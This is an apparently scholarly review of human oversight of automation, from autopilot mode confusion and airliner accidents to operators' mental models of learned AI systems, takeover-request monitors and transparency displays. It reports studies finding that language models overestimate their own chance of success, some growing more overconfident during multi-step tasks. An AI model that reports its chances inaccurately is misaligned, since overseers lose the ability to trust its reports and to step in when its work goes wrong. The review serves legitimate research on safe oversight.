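The autopilot of an MD-88 airliner has a pitch mode, which controls how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode, the aircraft climbs at a rate the pilot has chosen, and in airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps its speed constant. The pilot can also arm altitude capture, so the aircraft levels off at a chosen altitude. If capture is not armed, the climb has no altitude limit. Levelling off smoothly requires its own pitch mode. When the aircraft gets close to the chosen altitude with capture armed, the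 autopilot enters this levelling mode by itself and disarms capture.

In the simulator, a crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot entered the levelling mode. A tenth of a second after that, he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. He probably believed, roughly, that the pitch mode controlled how the aircraft climbed, and that capture controlled where it stopped and stayed armed until it got there.

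| Event | Machine: pitch mode | Machine: capture | Machine will level off at 5,000 feet? | Pilot's model: will it level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet and a rate of climb | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Captain selects airspeed mode | Airspeed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling | Disarmed | Yes | Yes |
| Captain turns the vertical speed wheel | Vertical speed | Disarmed | **No** | **Yes** |
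| Aircraft passes 5,000 feet | Vertical speed | Disarmed | No | Expected it to have levelled off |

The machine and the model diverge at the fourth row. Before the third row, the same turn of the wheel would only have changed the rate of climb. Now it took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing was left to stop the climb. As the aircraft went through 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He was wrong about that too, because capture had armed and then disarmed. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

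The mode confusion began when he turned the wheel, and the surprise came at 5,000 feet, perhaps a quarter of a minute later. In between, the only sign that the autopilot would not level off was a blank space where the display had shown that capture was armed. A warning before he acted would not have helped, because nobody can read a display in a tenth of a second.

A similar rule contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. In Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one he had set before. Within that range, selecting a lower altitude also switched the autopilot into a descent mode with the engines at idle. This was the least direct of the three ways to enter that mode. The pilot apparently did not expect a mode change and missed it. The crew found out ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

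### Comparing the machine with the pilot's model

Rushby's method is to write down both the machine and the pilot's model as state machines and let a computer look for any disagreement. A state machine consists of a list of possible states and rules for how each event changes one state into another. The machine's state here is its pitch mode and whether capture is armed. The pilot's model needs only one fact, whether the aircraft will level off. The two agree as long as this holds:

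pilot expects a level-off = (capture is armed OR the pitch mode is levelling)

The equals sign means that both sides are true or both are false. Starting from an initial state, the program tries every event: the pilot presses the capture button, the pilot picks one of three pitch modes, the aircraft comes near the altitude, or the aircraft reaches it. It then tries every event again from each new state until it finds a disagreement or runs out of new states. It found a disagreement in 0.24 seconds. In the sequence it found, the pilot arms capture, the aircraft comes near the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed, which matches what the captain had done.

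The method also catches mistakes in repairs. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft is actually holding its altitude. When Rushby added this to his version of the autopilot, the program found a new disagreement, in which a pilot who chose to hold the current altitude partway through a climb would disarm capture without expecting to. He fixed that, and the program found another, in which a second press of the capture button during levelling-off disarmed capture while the aircraft kept levelling off. After he made the autopilot ignore this press, the program found no more. It had tried six events in each of seven states, except for the press that the repair blocks, and these 41 steps covered everything the two descriptions allow.

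Rushby then added a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is armed, which produced many disagreements. He gave the pilot a light that was on exactly while capture was armed, and had the pilot consult it before every action. With the repaired autopilot, every action then had the result the pilot would have predicted. However, real pilots don't always look at the light as this pilot does.

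*Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) uses formal analysis to check whether a display gives operators the information they need. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani and Heymann) bases its analysis on descriptions of the machine's behaviour, the task, the user's model and the interface. The task matters because an operator needs to distinguish only the machine states that affect the job. Suppose the MD-88's display showed the pitch mode but not whether capture was armed. A climb that would stop at 5,000 feet would then look the same as one that would never stop. A pilot who joined the flight at that point could know all the rules and still be unable to tell which it was. Training in the rules would not fix this fault in the display.

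Degani and Heymann's material includes a pilot's report of an aircraft that kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute after altitude capture had disarmed. Neither pilot noticed. When a controller asked for their altitude, they were at 28,500 feet, and they immediately descended to 24,000. If the unwanted climb began at 24,000 feet, it had lasted about 15 minutes.

These methods need an explicit list of states, or at least rules that generate one, because the program has to visit every state and detect when none are left. An altitude could take countless values, so Rushby replaced it with "near" and "arrived". He could do this because the autopilot's rules show which distinctions affect its modes. These programs routinely handle tens of millions of states, but someone has to supply the list or the rules first, and a learned model comes with neither.

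Even when a system's rules are written down, a check that finds no problems applies only to the descriptions it was given. Rushby did not know whether his version matched the real MD-88, and he inferred the pilot's model from what a sensible pilot might believe. The analysis also leaves out attention, workload and whether the pilot recalls the right model at the right moment. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, later combined this kind of checking with simulations of pilot and aircraft over time to get the benefits of both. Formal checking is good at finding traps in a design before a crew encounters them in flight.

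### Three accidents

Ken Funk and colleagues reviewed the human factors problems that people in aviation saw in cockpit automation. These people considered the automation's complexity, and pilots' failures to understand it, major problems. Because the review covered perceived problems, it does not show how much misunderstanding contributes to accidents. Accident investigations give better evidence about that, though they seldom find a single cause.

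On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco too high. The pilot flying was still training on the 777. He selected a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. The crew had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was already below that, so the autopilot began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which in this mode put the automatic throttle into "hold". In hold, the automatic throttle leaves the levers where they are and does not control the speed, but he believed that it still would. The aircraft slowed to about 30 knots below its target speed, struck the seawall in front of the runway and broke up, and three passengers died.

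Boeing wrote the rule, so there was no model opacity. There was some display opacity, because the display showed the word "hold", which a pilot could easily take to mean that the system would hold the speed. The larger problem was that the pilot had misunderstood the mode. The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training did not adequately describe the system's complexities. It also found that the crew had mismanaged the descent, monitored the airspeed poorly and waited too long to abandon the landing, and it cited fatigue and weak supervision by the instructor. The display showed the airspeed throughout, and a pilot who looked at it in time could have saved the aircraft without knowing anything about the hold mode.

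The crew of Flight 447, by contrast, identified the automation's mode correctly. When the autopilot disconnected, the flight controls also switched to a set of rules without the usual protection against a stall. The co-pilot who was not flying read this out from the display within seconds. But no message on the screen directly identified the airspeed readings as unreliable. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, vanished and returned several times. At times it indicated that the nose should go up, which BEA thought might have encouraged the pilot to pull back. The problem was display opacity, made worse by an abrupt takeover in which the instruments contradicted one another. Gaps in the pilots' training and the breakdown of cooperation between them also contributed.

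The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 could not have understood MCAS, a function of their Boeing 737 MAX, because Boeing had not described it in their manuals. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the airflow. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on one sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he passed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

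An engineer could have explained this function to a pilot in a minute. It was opaque because of a decision about what to tell pilots, and the display made it more so, because an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on that aircraft. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing guidance among several contributing factors. They also found that Boeing had made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, that the function depended on a single sensor, and that a repair shop had miscalibrated that sensor on this aircraft.

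Two other flights complicate the lesson. The day before the crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. They knew nothing of MCAS either, but with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the motor that moves the tail surface and landed safely. Their flight is an example of the exception to premise 1, in which a standard response works without an understanding of the cause. In March 2019, after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. That crew also cut the power, but they were flying too fast to move the surface by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. They knew MCAS existed but did not have enough time or strength to overcome it.

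### What readable rules can do for an operator

These cases weaken one reason for believing premise 3, that model opacity leaves operators with worse mental models than written rules would. The realistic comparison is between operators of learned models and actual users of rule-based machines, who may not understand them either. Most of Sarter and Woods's pilots, for example, couldn't say how to stop the automatic throttle when aborting a take-off at low speed. The full logic of an airliner's automation can fill dozens of pages of diagrams, much of it for conditions that rarely arise.

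A rule in an engineer's files helps the pilot only if someone uses it. Instructors can teach it. Boeing was able to tell airlines what MCAS did and when within two weeks of the Lion Air crash because its engineers already knew. Analysts can check the rules, as Rushby did when he found two further problems in a proposed repair. Designers can use them to identify which hidden fact the pilot needs and build a display for it, such as a light for altitude capture.

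The accidents happened partly because manufacturers and airlines had not put enough effort into all of this. Teaching also has limits, since a pilot who can recite a rule may still not apply it under pressure. Practice seems to help. When Sarter and Woods asked pilots what happens if they demand too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, none of the six in training knew, while nine of the 14 with experience in service did. The groups were small, and the experienced pilots may have differed in other ways. Still, pilots who had not learned the answer from flying could have looked it up.

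Premise 3 is therefore most plausible as a claim that readable rules help operators indirectly, through manuals, training and displays. That advantage should grow as an airline uses the rules more, and an experiment that gave both groups of operators only a bare interface could miss it.

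## What learned models change for the operator's mental model

A learned model has no written rules for an instructor to teach or an analyst to check. This alone doesn't establish premise 3, since many pilots don't know the rules of their own autopilots, and people can learn a lot about a machine by watching it. To take over, operators most need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong. Premise 3 therefore depends on how well they can learn this about an opaque system. This knowledge matters less if the system can reliably warn them of its own failures.

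### Four reasons to expect worse mental models

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley gives four main reasons why people should find learned models harder to understand than older automation. Only one of them, that machine learning produces no distinct rules to inspect, is purely about model opacity. Even developers often don't know which features of a situation their system relies on. Operators have to learn from experience how the system behaves, and Endsley notes that they often get it wrong.

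Her next reason is that the limits of a learned model are hidden. A model tends to do worse in situations that its training data did not cover, and its developers may not know which situations those are. The users, who are usually different people, know even less. The problem is mainly with limits that the developers haven't found. Testing a driving system in snow, for example, could reveal a weakness there, and if the developers then don't tell the drivers about it, the fault lies in user training.

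Model opacity still contributes, because it takes away one way of finding the system's limits. Rushby's program could visit every state of a simplified autopilot, but the developers of a large learned model mostly have to try cases and see what happens. Trials can miss dangerous conditions. If one comes up at random about once in 10,000 hours, there is a 37% chance that it will not come up at all in 10,000 hours of testing.

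Endsley's third reason is that the system changes. She had in mind systems that keep learning during use, though many models stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. Either way, the operator's mental model can become outdated without their noticing. Updating a program with written rules can have the same effect, but its engineers can list the rules they changed, while the developers of a learned model have to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results.

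Finally, some AI systems communicate in fluent language that can leave out the cues people normally use to judge information, such as its source, its age and whether other information conflicts with it. Endsley cites an early 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80% of 100 topics known for misinformation. That result is weak evidence about current models, but missing cues are still a problem in any interface that omits them. The problem is display opacity, since a program with written rules that printed equally confident sentences would mislead people in the same way. A designer can improve either system by showing sources.

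Some of Endsley's claims about what AI can do are now out of date. She wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information it held and predict the next words, and that machine learning handled novel situations poorly. By late 2025, researchers were routinely testing language models on software repairs that took dozens of steps. But her reasons for expecting operators to have poor mental models don't depend on AI being weak. A more capable system may even be harder to learn about, because its operators see fewer failures.

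Knowing how a system works may also be less useful than it sounds. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes made ungrammatical suggestions. Some participants had read a description of what the assistant does, and others of how it works. The second group understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The experiment was small and did not test takeover, but it suggests that explaining how a system works can make people comfortable with it without helping them notice its mistakes.

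### How people learn where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn a system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. They had online workers play a game in which objects such as small blue circles came down an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. Workers who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned them nothing.

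The researchers had assigned the defects at random, so nobody could learn to recognise them. Workers could only learn when to trust Marvin. If Marvin was right 80% of the time, a worker who always accepted its answer would earn nothing on average:

0.8 × 4 cents − 0.2 × 16 cents = 0

For one worker, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. After another mistake with a red one, she apparently realised that colour didn't matter. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

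Workers did better when the error boundary was simple. A single pattern, such as red squares, was easier than a pair, such as red squares and small circles. Workers generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible explanations to consider.

Consistency mattered even more. In some versions of the game, Marvin erred on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern, but never on other objects. Workers still improved, though with more difficulty. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to half.

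These results count against a strong version of premise 3. The workers had no explanation of how Marvin reached its answers, yet many of them learned exactly when it would fail. They needed its errors to be simple and consistent, and an opaque system's errors can be both. But each condition had only 25 workers, and the researchers removed the worst-performing quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried and failed to learn.

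*Beyond Accuracy* also gives a reason to expect a model's errors to look less regular outside the game. A person and a model often have different information about the same case. Two patients may look alike to a doctor when the model's inputs include a recent test result that separates them. The model's errors then seem random to the doctor, even if they follow a strict pattern. Displaying the model's inputs might reveal the pattern if it is simple enough to see.

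An operator who learns the pattern behind an AI's failures can prevent them as well as decide when to step in. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which researchers had planted failures in the AI. For example, it would stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this drew the enemies out of that corner, so the failure never happened. They needed to know the condition that triggered the failure, but not how the AI represented that condition.

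Developers can try to give operators this knowledge directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well a system performs on particular groups of cases, which developers can learn through testing. This helps operators understand the system's limits but does not make the model less opaque.

### When an update moves the errors

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses an invented example to explain how a more accurate AI system can lead to worse decisions. A doctor has spent a year with an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but whose errors fall on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and continues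 to trust its predictions for them.

In a test with Marvin, workers judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the remaining errors stayed within the old pattern, for instance shrinking from all blue squares to small blue squares. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. These workers did worse than those whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to learn the error boundary again.

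The researchers measure the disruption with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The experiment used simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, trained first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every model, but the scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means the new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old version had got right. The increase in training data was unusually large, so an ordinary update would probably introduce fewer new errors.

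Developers can reduce the problem by changing what they train the new version to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises new errors. The researchers could raise compatibility up to a point with little loss of accuracy, after which the loss grew. Nobody has to understand either version to use the method, but it needs a set of cases that resemble the ones operators will see. Such a set is easier to assemble for loan applications than for a general-purpose assistant.

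### Can people predict where current models fail?

Both of these studies are from 2019 and used a very simple stand-in for AI. Today's language models sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. This makes it unreliable to predict a model's abilities the way we would predict a person's. Someone who can write a good poem can usually add two numbers, so people who see a model write poems assume that it can do basic arithmetic.

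In the preprint *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue that people misjudge generative AI when they borrow a mental model from older machines or from human teamwork. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well if people can't find out where it is unreliable. The paper calls this "opacity", though the problem it describes is that people don't know the model's limits.

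Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested whether jagged errors put people off in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with 50 cents paid for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids differed by only about a cent between errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones, which could easily be due to chance.

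The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to make the tool seem less predictable, but later suggested that people may accept a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People aren't confused, for example, that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. Both error patterns in the experiment were fairly clear because participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. However, the main measure was the average bid, which shows how much people relied on the tool but not whether they relied on it for the right diagrams.

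In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's errors have learnable patterns, using 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the skill each one requires. They looked for skills on which a model failed at least once in three attempts. They found five for the older GPT-3.5, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o they found only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a person who learned that pattern perfectly would have no warning of nearly 89% of GPT-4o's errors.

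This fits the worry that better models are harder to learn about, though it is only one comparison on one set of problems. Sorting the problems differently might reveal more patterns. The researchers also left out one skill with 0% accuracy, which would have been especially easy to teach.

Teaching people the patterns helped them anticipate when a model would fail, but it did not make people and model together more accurate. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may rightly distrust an answer without being able to find a better one. Similarly, an operator who has to take over can notice a failure and still lack the skill to deal with it. Automatic methods also had mixed success in recovering the patterns, which the researchers already knew from how the problems were sorted.

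The models in this study were already old when it was published, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. There is still little direct evidence about how well people can predict the newest models.

### Systems that ask for help

Operators would need to predict failures less often if the system could recognise them and issue a takeover request. For example, it could estimate its chance of success and request help when the estimate is low.

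Such estimates can be poorly calibrated or discriminate poorly. A system is well calibrated if its estimates match its success rate, so that it completes about 90% of the tasks it rates at 90%. It discriminates well if it gives higher estimates to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail. Discrimination matters more for takeover requests. Suppose a system estimates a 95% chance of success on tasks it completes and 85% on tasks it fails. It is badly overconfident about the failures, but a designer can still separate them by triggering a request below 90%. If it estimates 95% for every task, no threshold can separate the failures from the successes.

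Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to predict their own success. On 1,140 short programming tasks, every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. The researchers then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, with tasks chosen so that a model would fail about half of them. Even after seeing their own failures, all the models kept predicting success more than half the time. Some learned to earn more, but mainly by turning down more contracts, and they improved little at telling good ones from bad.

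The third experiment is closest to supervising a system at work. Ten models attempted multi-step software repairs and estimated their chance of success after each step. Only four of the ten distinguished successes from failures significantly better at the end than at the start. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along. A system that does this could become less likely to ask for help as its work goes wrong. Newer models may do better, and Barkan and colleagues expect that calibration could improve rapidly.

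Another approach is to check whether the input is unfamiliar. A separate monitoring program compares each new input with the training data and requests a takeover if the two differ too much. Endsley recommends that AI systems be able to detect when a situation is beyond their capabilities. If a car was trained in a warm climate, the monitor might catch the first snowfall. It would miss a failure on an ordinary-looking road, and it might raise an alarm over an oddly painted lorry that the car could handle.

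Even a fairly good monitor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a system runs for 10,000 hours and fails 10 times. Its monitor catches 8 of the failures and also raises 100 false alarms. If each failure or false alarm falls in a separate hour, the hours divide up like this:

| | System fails | System works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor requests takeover | 8 | 100 | 108 |
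| Monitor stays silent | 2 | 9,890 | 9,892 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in only 1% of the hours when the system is working. Yet only 8 of its 108 requests are genuine, or 7.4%. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year would get about 20 false alarms a year and one or two genuine requests, plus a silent failure every two and a half years or so. By then the operator would have good reason to doubt any request, and little reason to look for trouble when there was none. (The false alarms would at least provide some practice at taking control.)

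A designer can make the monitor less sensitive, but this usually turns some genuine requests into silent failures. Making the system more reliable also makes each request less likely to be genuine. If the system failed once in 10,000 hours and the monitor stayed the same, fewer than 1% of requests would be genuine.

This arithmetic applies to any alarm for rare events, including alarms on machines with written rules. Better knowledge of the system's limits would lead to fewer false alarms. In the earlier valve example, nobody could interpret the network, but the warning light never gave a false alarm because the engineers had tested every pair of readings.

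### Dogs, colleagues and the case for experience

Riders, dog handlers and office workers can't inspect the minds of the partners they depend on, but they learn to recognise when a horse is about to bolt or a colleague can't handle a task. If experience is enough for them, it may be enough for the operators of learned models, which is probably the best objection to premise 3.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares soldiers working with AI systems to handlers working with military dogs. A dog is opaque and sometimes disobeys, but a handler who has lived and trained with it has a feel for when it might misbehave. Wood thinks that familiarity matters more than transparency here, and that pilots and tank commanders develop a similar feel for their machines. He therefore wants the people who will supervise an AI system to be present while its developers train it, to see what data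 it learns from and what mistakes it makes, and to try to trick it into failing.

Wood and Rebera (2026) make a similar case for practical judgement in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. They argue that experienced people notice what matters in a situation without applying a rule, and that they can use this ability to judge the AI system itself. "Getting to know" a system means learning what it can do, in what conditions, and what it looks like when it is close to its limits.

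Both papers offer philosophical arguments and report no experiments on takeover. Wood concedes that trust based on familiarity doesn't always bring the ability to predict, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. Wood and Rebera say that people should not deploy an opaque system without at least a minimal understanding of what mistakes it might make and how serious those could be. So neither paper claims that experience alone is enough, and the knowledge both consider essential is mostly about the system's limits.

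Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that runs out, and advise commanders to turn to an opaque system mainly when they would otherwise have too many decisions to make well. But a commander who is already overloaded has little attention left for noticing that the system has failed. Wood and Rebera also recommend limiting where and when such a system may act. This would help, but the commander would still need some spare capacity to take over.

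Operators also learn slowly from experience when failures are rare. The worker needed about 45 rounds to learn that Marvin failed on small circles. If Marvin was wrong in a fifth of them, she saw nine errors, and she found out about each one immediately. The operator of a system that fails once in 1,000 hours would have to work full time for four and a half years to see nine failures. Dog handlers have far more to learn from because dogs make small mistakes every day.

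The owners of AI systems can partly make up for this by pooling experience. When many identical systems are in use, all their operators can learn from a failure in one, as airlines learn from incident reports. But identical systems also share weaknesses. Wood acknowledges that a fault in networked military systems could spread across many platforms at once, a risk that a frightened dog does not pose.

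New conditions are harder to prepare for. A handler can often guess how a dog will react to something it has never met, because people also feel fear and excitement and can recognise the signs. Wood notes that AI systems fail for different reasons, such as programming errors, bad training data or deliberate interference, so a handler would have to learn different signs. A failing system might also show no signs. A human colleague will often say when a task is beyond them, but the language models that Barkan and colleagues tested tended to overestimate their chances of success. Wood concludes that handlers should always expect trouble in novel environments. This is sensible, but it only helps if the operator can tell that the environment is novel for the system, and a road that looks ordinary to a driver may not resemble anything in the training data.

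An operator's experience with a model can become misleading after an update. A developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a dog's character rarely changes that quickly. Wood and Rebera observe that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. Pooled reports also lose some of their value, because a failure in the old version may be little help in predicting how the new one will behave.

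Operators can therefore rely on experience instead of readable rules when a system fails fairly often, in recognisable ways, and stays the same long enough for them to learn how it fails. For a very reliable system that changes every few months, they would need the developers to test each new version, tell them where it now makes errors, and give them time to practise before they have to rely on it.

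## Whether showing operators more helps when the system fails

Display transparency means showing the operator the system's state, reasons, forecasts or input data while it works. Designers can do this even if nobody can read the underlying model. If operators struggle with takeover partly because the display doesn't show what they need to know, a better display should help them. The evidence for this is strongest for displays of the situation the operator has to deal with. The evidence is more mixed for displays of the machine's own reasoning, and few researchers have let the system fail and measured how well people recovered.

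### Three levels of transparency

Much of the research uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Jessie Chen and colleagues developed it for military operators who work with fairly independent software agents, adapting Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At Level 1, the display shows the agent's aims and current actions. Level 2 adds its reasons, and Level 3 adds its forecasts and their uncertainty.

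Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) used a display of this kind in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Participants chose an uninhabited vehicle, such as a drone, for each mission. A decision aid called the Recommender named the best vehicle as Plan A and an alternative as Plan B. The right choice depended on each vehicle's capabilities, such as how well it avoided detection, on how much each capability mattered for the mission, and on conditions that affected those capabilities.

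An invented mission shows what each level adds. Suppose the aid scores each vehicle like this:

score = sum of (importance of each capability × the vehicle's rating for it)

Avoiding detection has a weight of 0.5, speed 0.3 and range 0.2. The first vehicle's ratings are 8, 4 and 6, so it scores 6.4. The second vehicle's are 5, 8 and 7, so it scores 6.3. A Level 1 display would show only that the first vehicle is Plan A and the second is Plan B. A Level 2 display would add the ratings and weights, so the operator could see that the choice was very close. A Level 3 display might also show an expected arrival time with a margin of error.

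Suppose the wind has changed along the first vehicle's route, but the aid is still using an old weather report. The vehicle's speed rating should be 2, which would reduce its score to 5.8 and make Plan B the better choice. This is a silent failure, and a Level 1 display doesn't reveal it. A Level 2 display shows the speed rating of 4, so the operator can compare it with actual conditions and question it, but only if they know about the wind.

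Gegoff and colleagues compared a display showing the first two levels with one showing all three. They didn't test Level 1 alone because it had consistently led to poor results in earlier research.

Model opacity mainly affects Level 2. The reasons for the example aid's choice are the ratings and their importance, so a designer can simply display them. A neural network that chose vehicles would have no such list of reasons. Its designers could still show its choice, its input data and a forecast, though the operator might not be able to rely on its estimate of its own chances of success. The harm model opacity does to operators through their displays therefore depends on how much they gain from seeing reasons.

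The SAT model may not be a reliable guide to whether showing operators more helps when the system fails. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed the attempts to validate the model and found them unconvincing. Designers disagreed about which information belonged to which level, even in interfaces from the laboratory where the model began. Two "Level 2" displays could therefore show different information, which makes the results hard to combine. Performance sometimes improved with each added level and sometimes did not, and effects on workload were mostly weak or absent. Several of the experiments did not report on situation awareness, which the model is named after, and those that did found small effects or none. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a baseline condition without the model's information, to show whether some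 of it is better than none.

They also point out that "transparent" has two nearly opposite meanings. In human factors, it usually means that people can see into the automation. In fields such as remote operation and network design, it means that people hardly notice the technology because they see through it to their task. Boeing treated MCAS in the second way. According to Skraaning and colleagues, the company had considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged it with the failure indicator for another system.

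Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that designers should always show operators more. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects for a loss of grip, and they see little reason to show drivers how it works. Hiding a function makes sense if nobody will ever have to intervene in it. Boeing wrongly assumed this was true of MCAS.

### Showing controllers the traffic

The best evidence that a display can help at a first failure comes from the air traffic research described earlier, in which an aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have created a new conflict. Controllers normally see traffic from above on radar, which makes it hard to picture climbs and descents. Half of the 48 participants also had a vertical display, which shows traffic from the side. Trapsilawati and Chen's *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and SA* describes a display of this kind that gives the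 time and altitude at which an aircraft will reach each point on its route. In that paper's set-up, the aid proposed a manoeuvre two minutes before a conflict.

Suppose the aid advises one aircraft to climb from 30,000 to 32,000 feet to avoid another, but a third aircraft is due to cross the first one's path at 32,000 feet. In a top-down view, the third aircraft looks much the same whatever its altitude. The vertical display shows the two paths meeting, so the controller can reject the advice without knowing how the aid produced it.

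Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, report that the aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7% and reduced workload by 46.4% compared with manual work. When the aid first failed, the situation awareness that the vertical display supported "offset the performance decrements by 30%". This could mean that controllers avoided 30% of the loss, or that their success rate was 30 percentage points higher. For example, if their success rate would have fallen from 90% to 50% without the display, it would fall to 62% on the first reading and 80% on the second. Wickens, who worked on the research, describes the reduction in the performance loss as large, which fits the second reading better.

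The vertical display also improved performance slightly when the aid was working, and it reduced workload. Wickens calls this a possible "free lunch". Designers can also limit the damage from a first failure by automating less, but then they lose some of the automation's benefit when it works.

Participants with the display also had better situation awareness in every condition, as measured by questions about the airspace, such as the relative altitude of a particular flight. These questions partly tested whether people could read altitudes from a display designed to show them. The result at the first failure is therefore more informative, though it comes from only about 24 people in each group. An earlier paper, *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (2017), reports that both the aid and the vertical display helped novices as well as professional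 controllers, in light and heavy traffic.

Wickens counts this display as transparency because it shows the raw data that the automation uses. But it shows none of the aid's reasons, and a designer could pair the same display with a neural network. The research suggests that designers can make some failures easier to handle by reducing display opacity, even if the model remains unreadable. The research does not show whether controllers would have done even better if they had known why the aid gave its advice.

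### Mixed results in other settings

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 controlled experiments on displays that let people see into the automation. They found a general trend towards benefits, with variation between tasks and types of agent. The results were promising for situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents.

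The review also covered tasks in which people only monitored, but its positive conclusion did not include them. This matters because an operator waiting for a failure spends most of the time monitoring. Responding to a proposal is also easier than many takeovers. A controller who gets bad advice can reject it before it affects any aircraft, whereas a pilot may get control back when the aircraft is already close to a stall.

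Two of the best results come from nuclear power. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope plant simulators. In the first two, they made the automation of individual plant components more visible. An interlock, for example, blocks an action until certain conditions hold. If a pump won't start and the panel shows only "stopped", the crew can't tell whether the pump is broken or an interlock is holding it back. If the panel shows the active interlock, they know what to fix. Both experiments appeared to confirm that transparency helps crews perform better.

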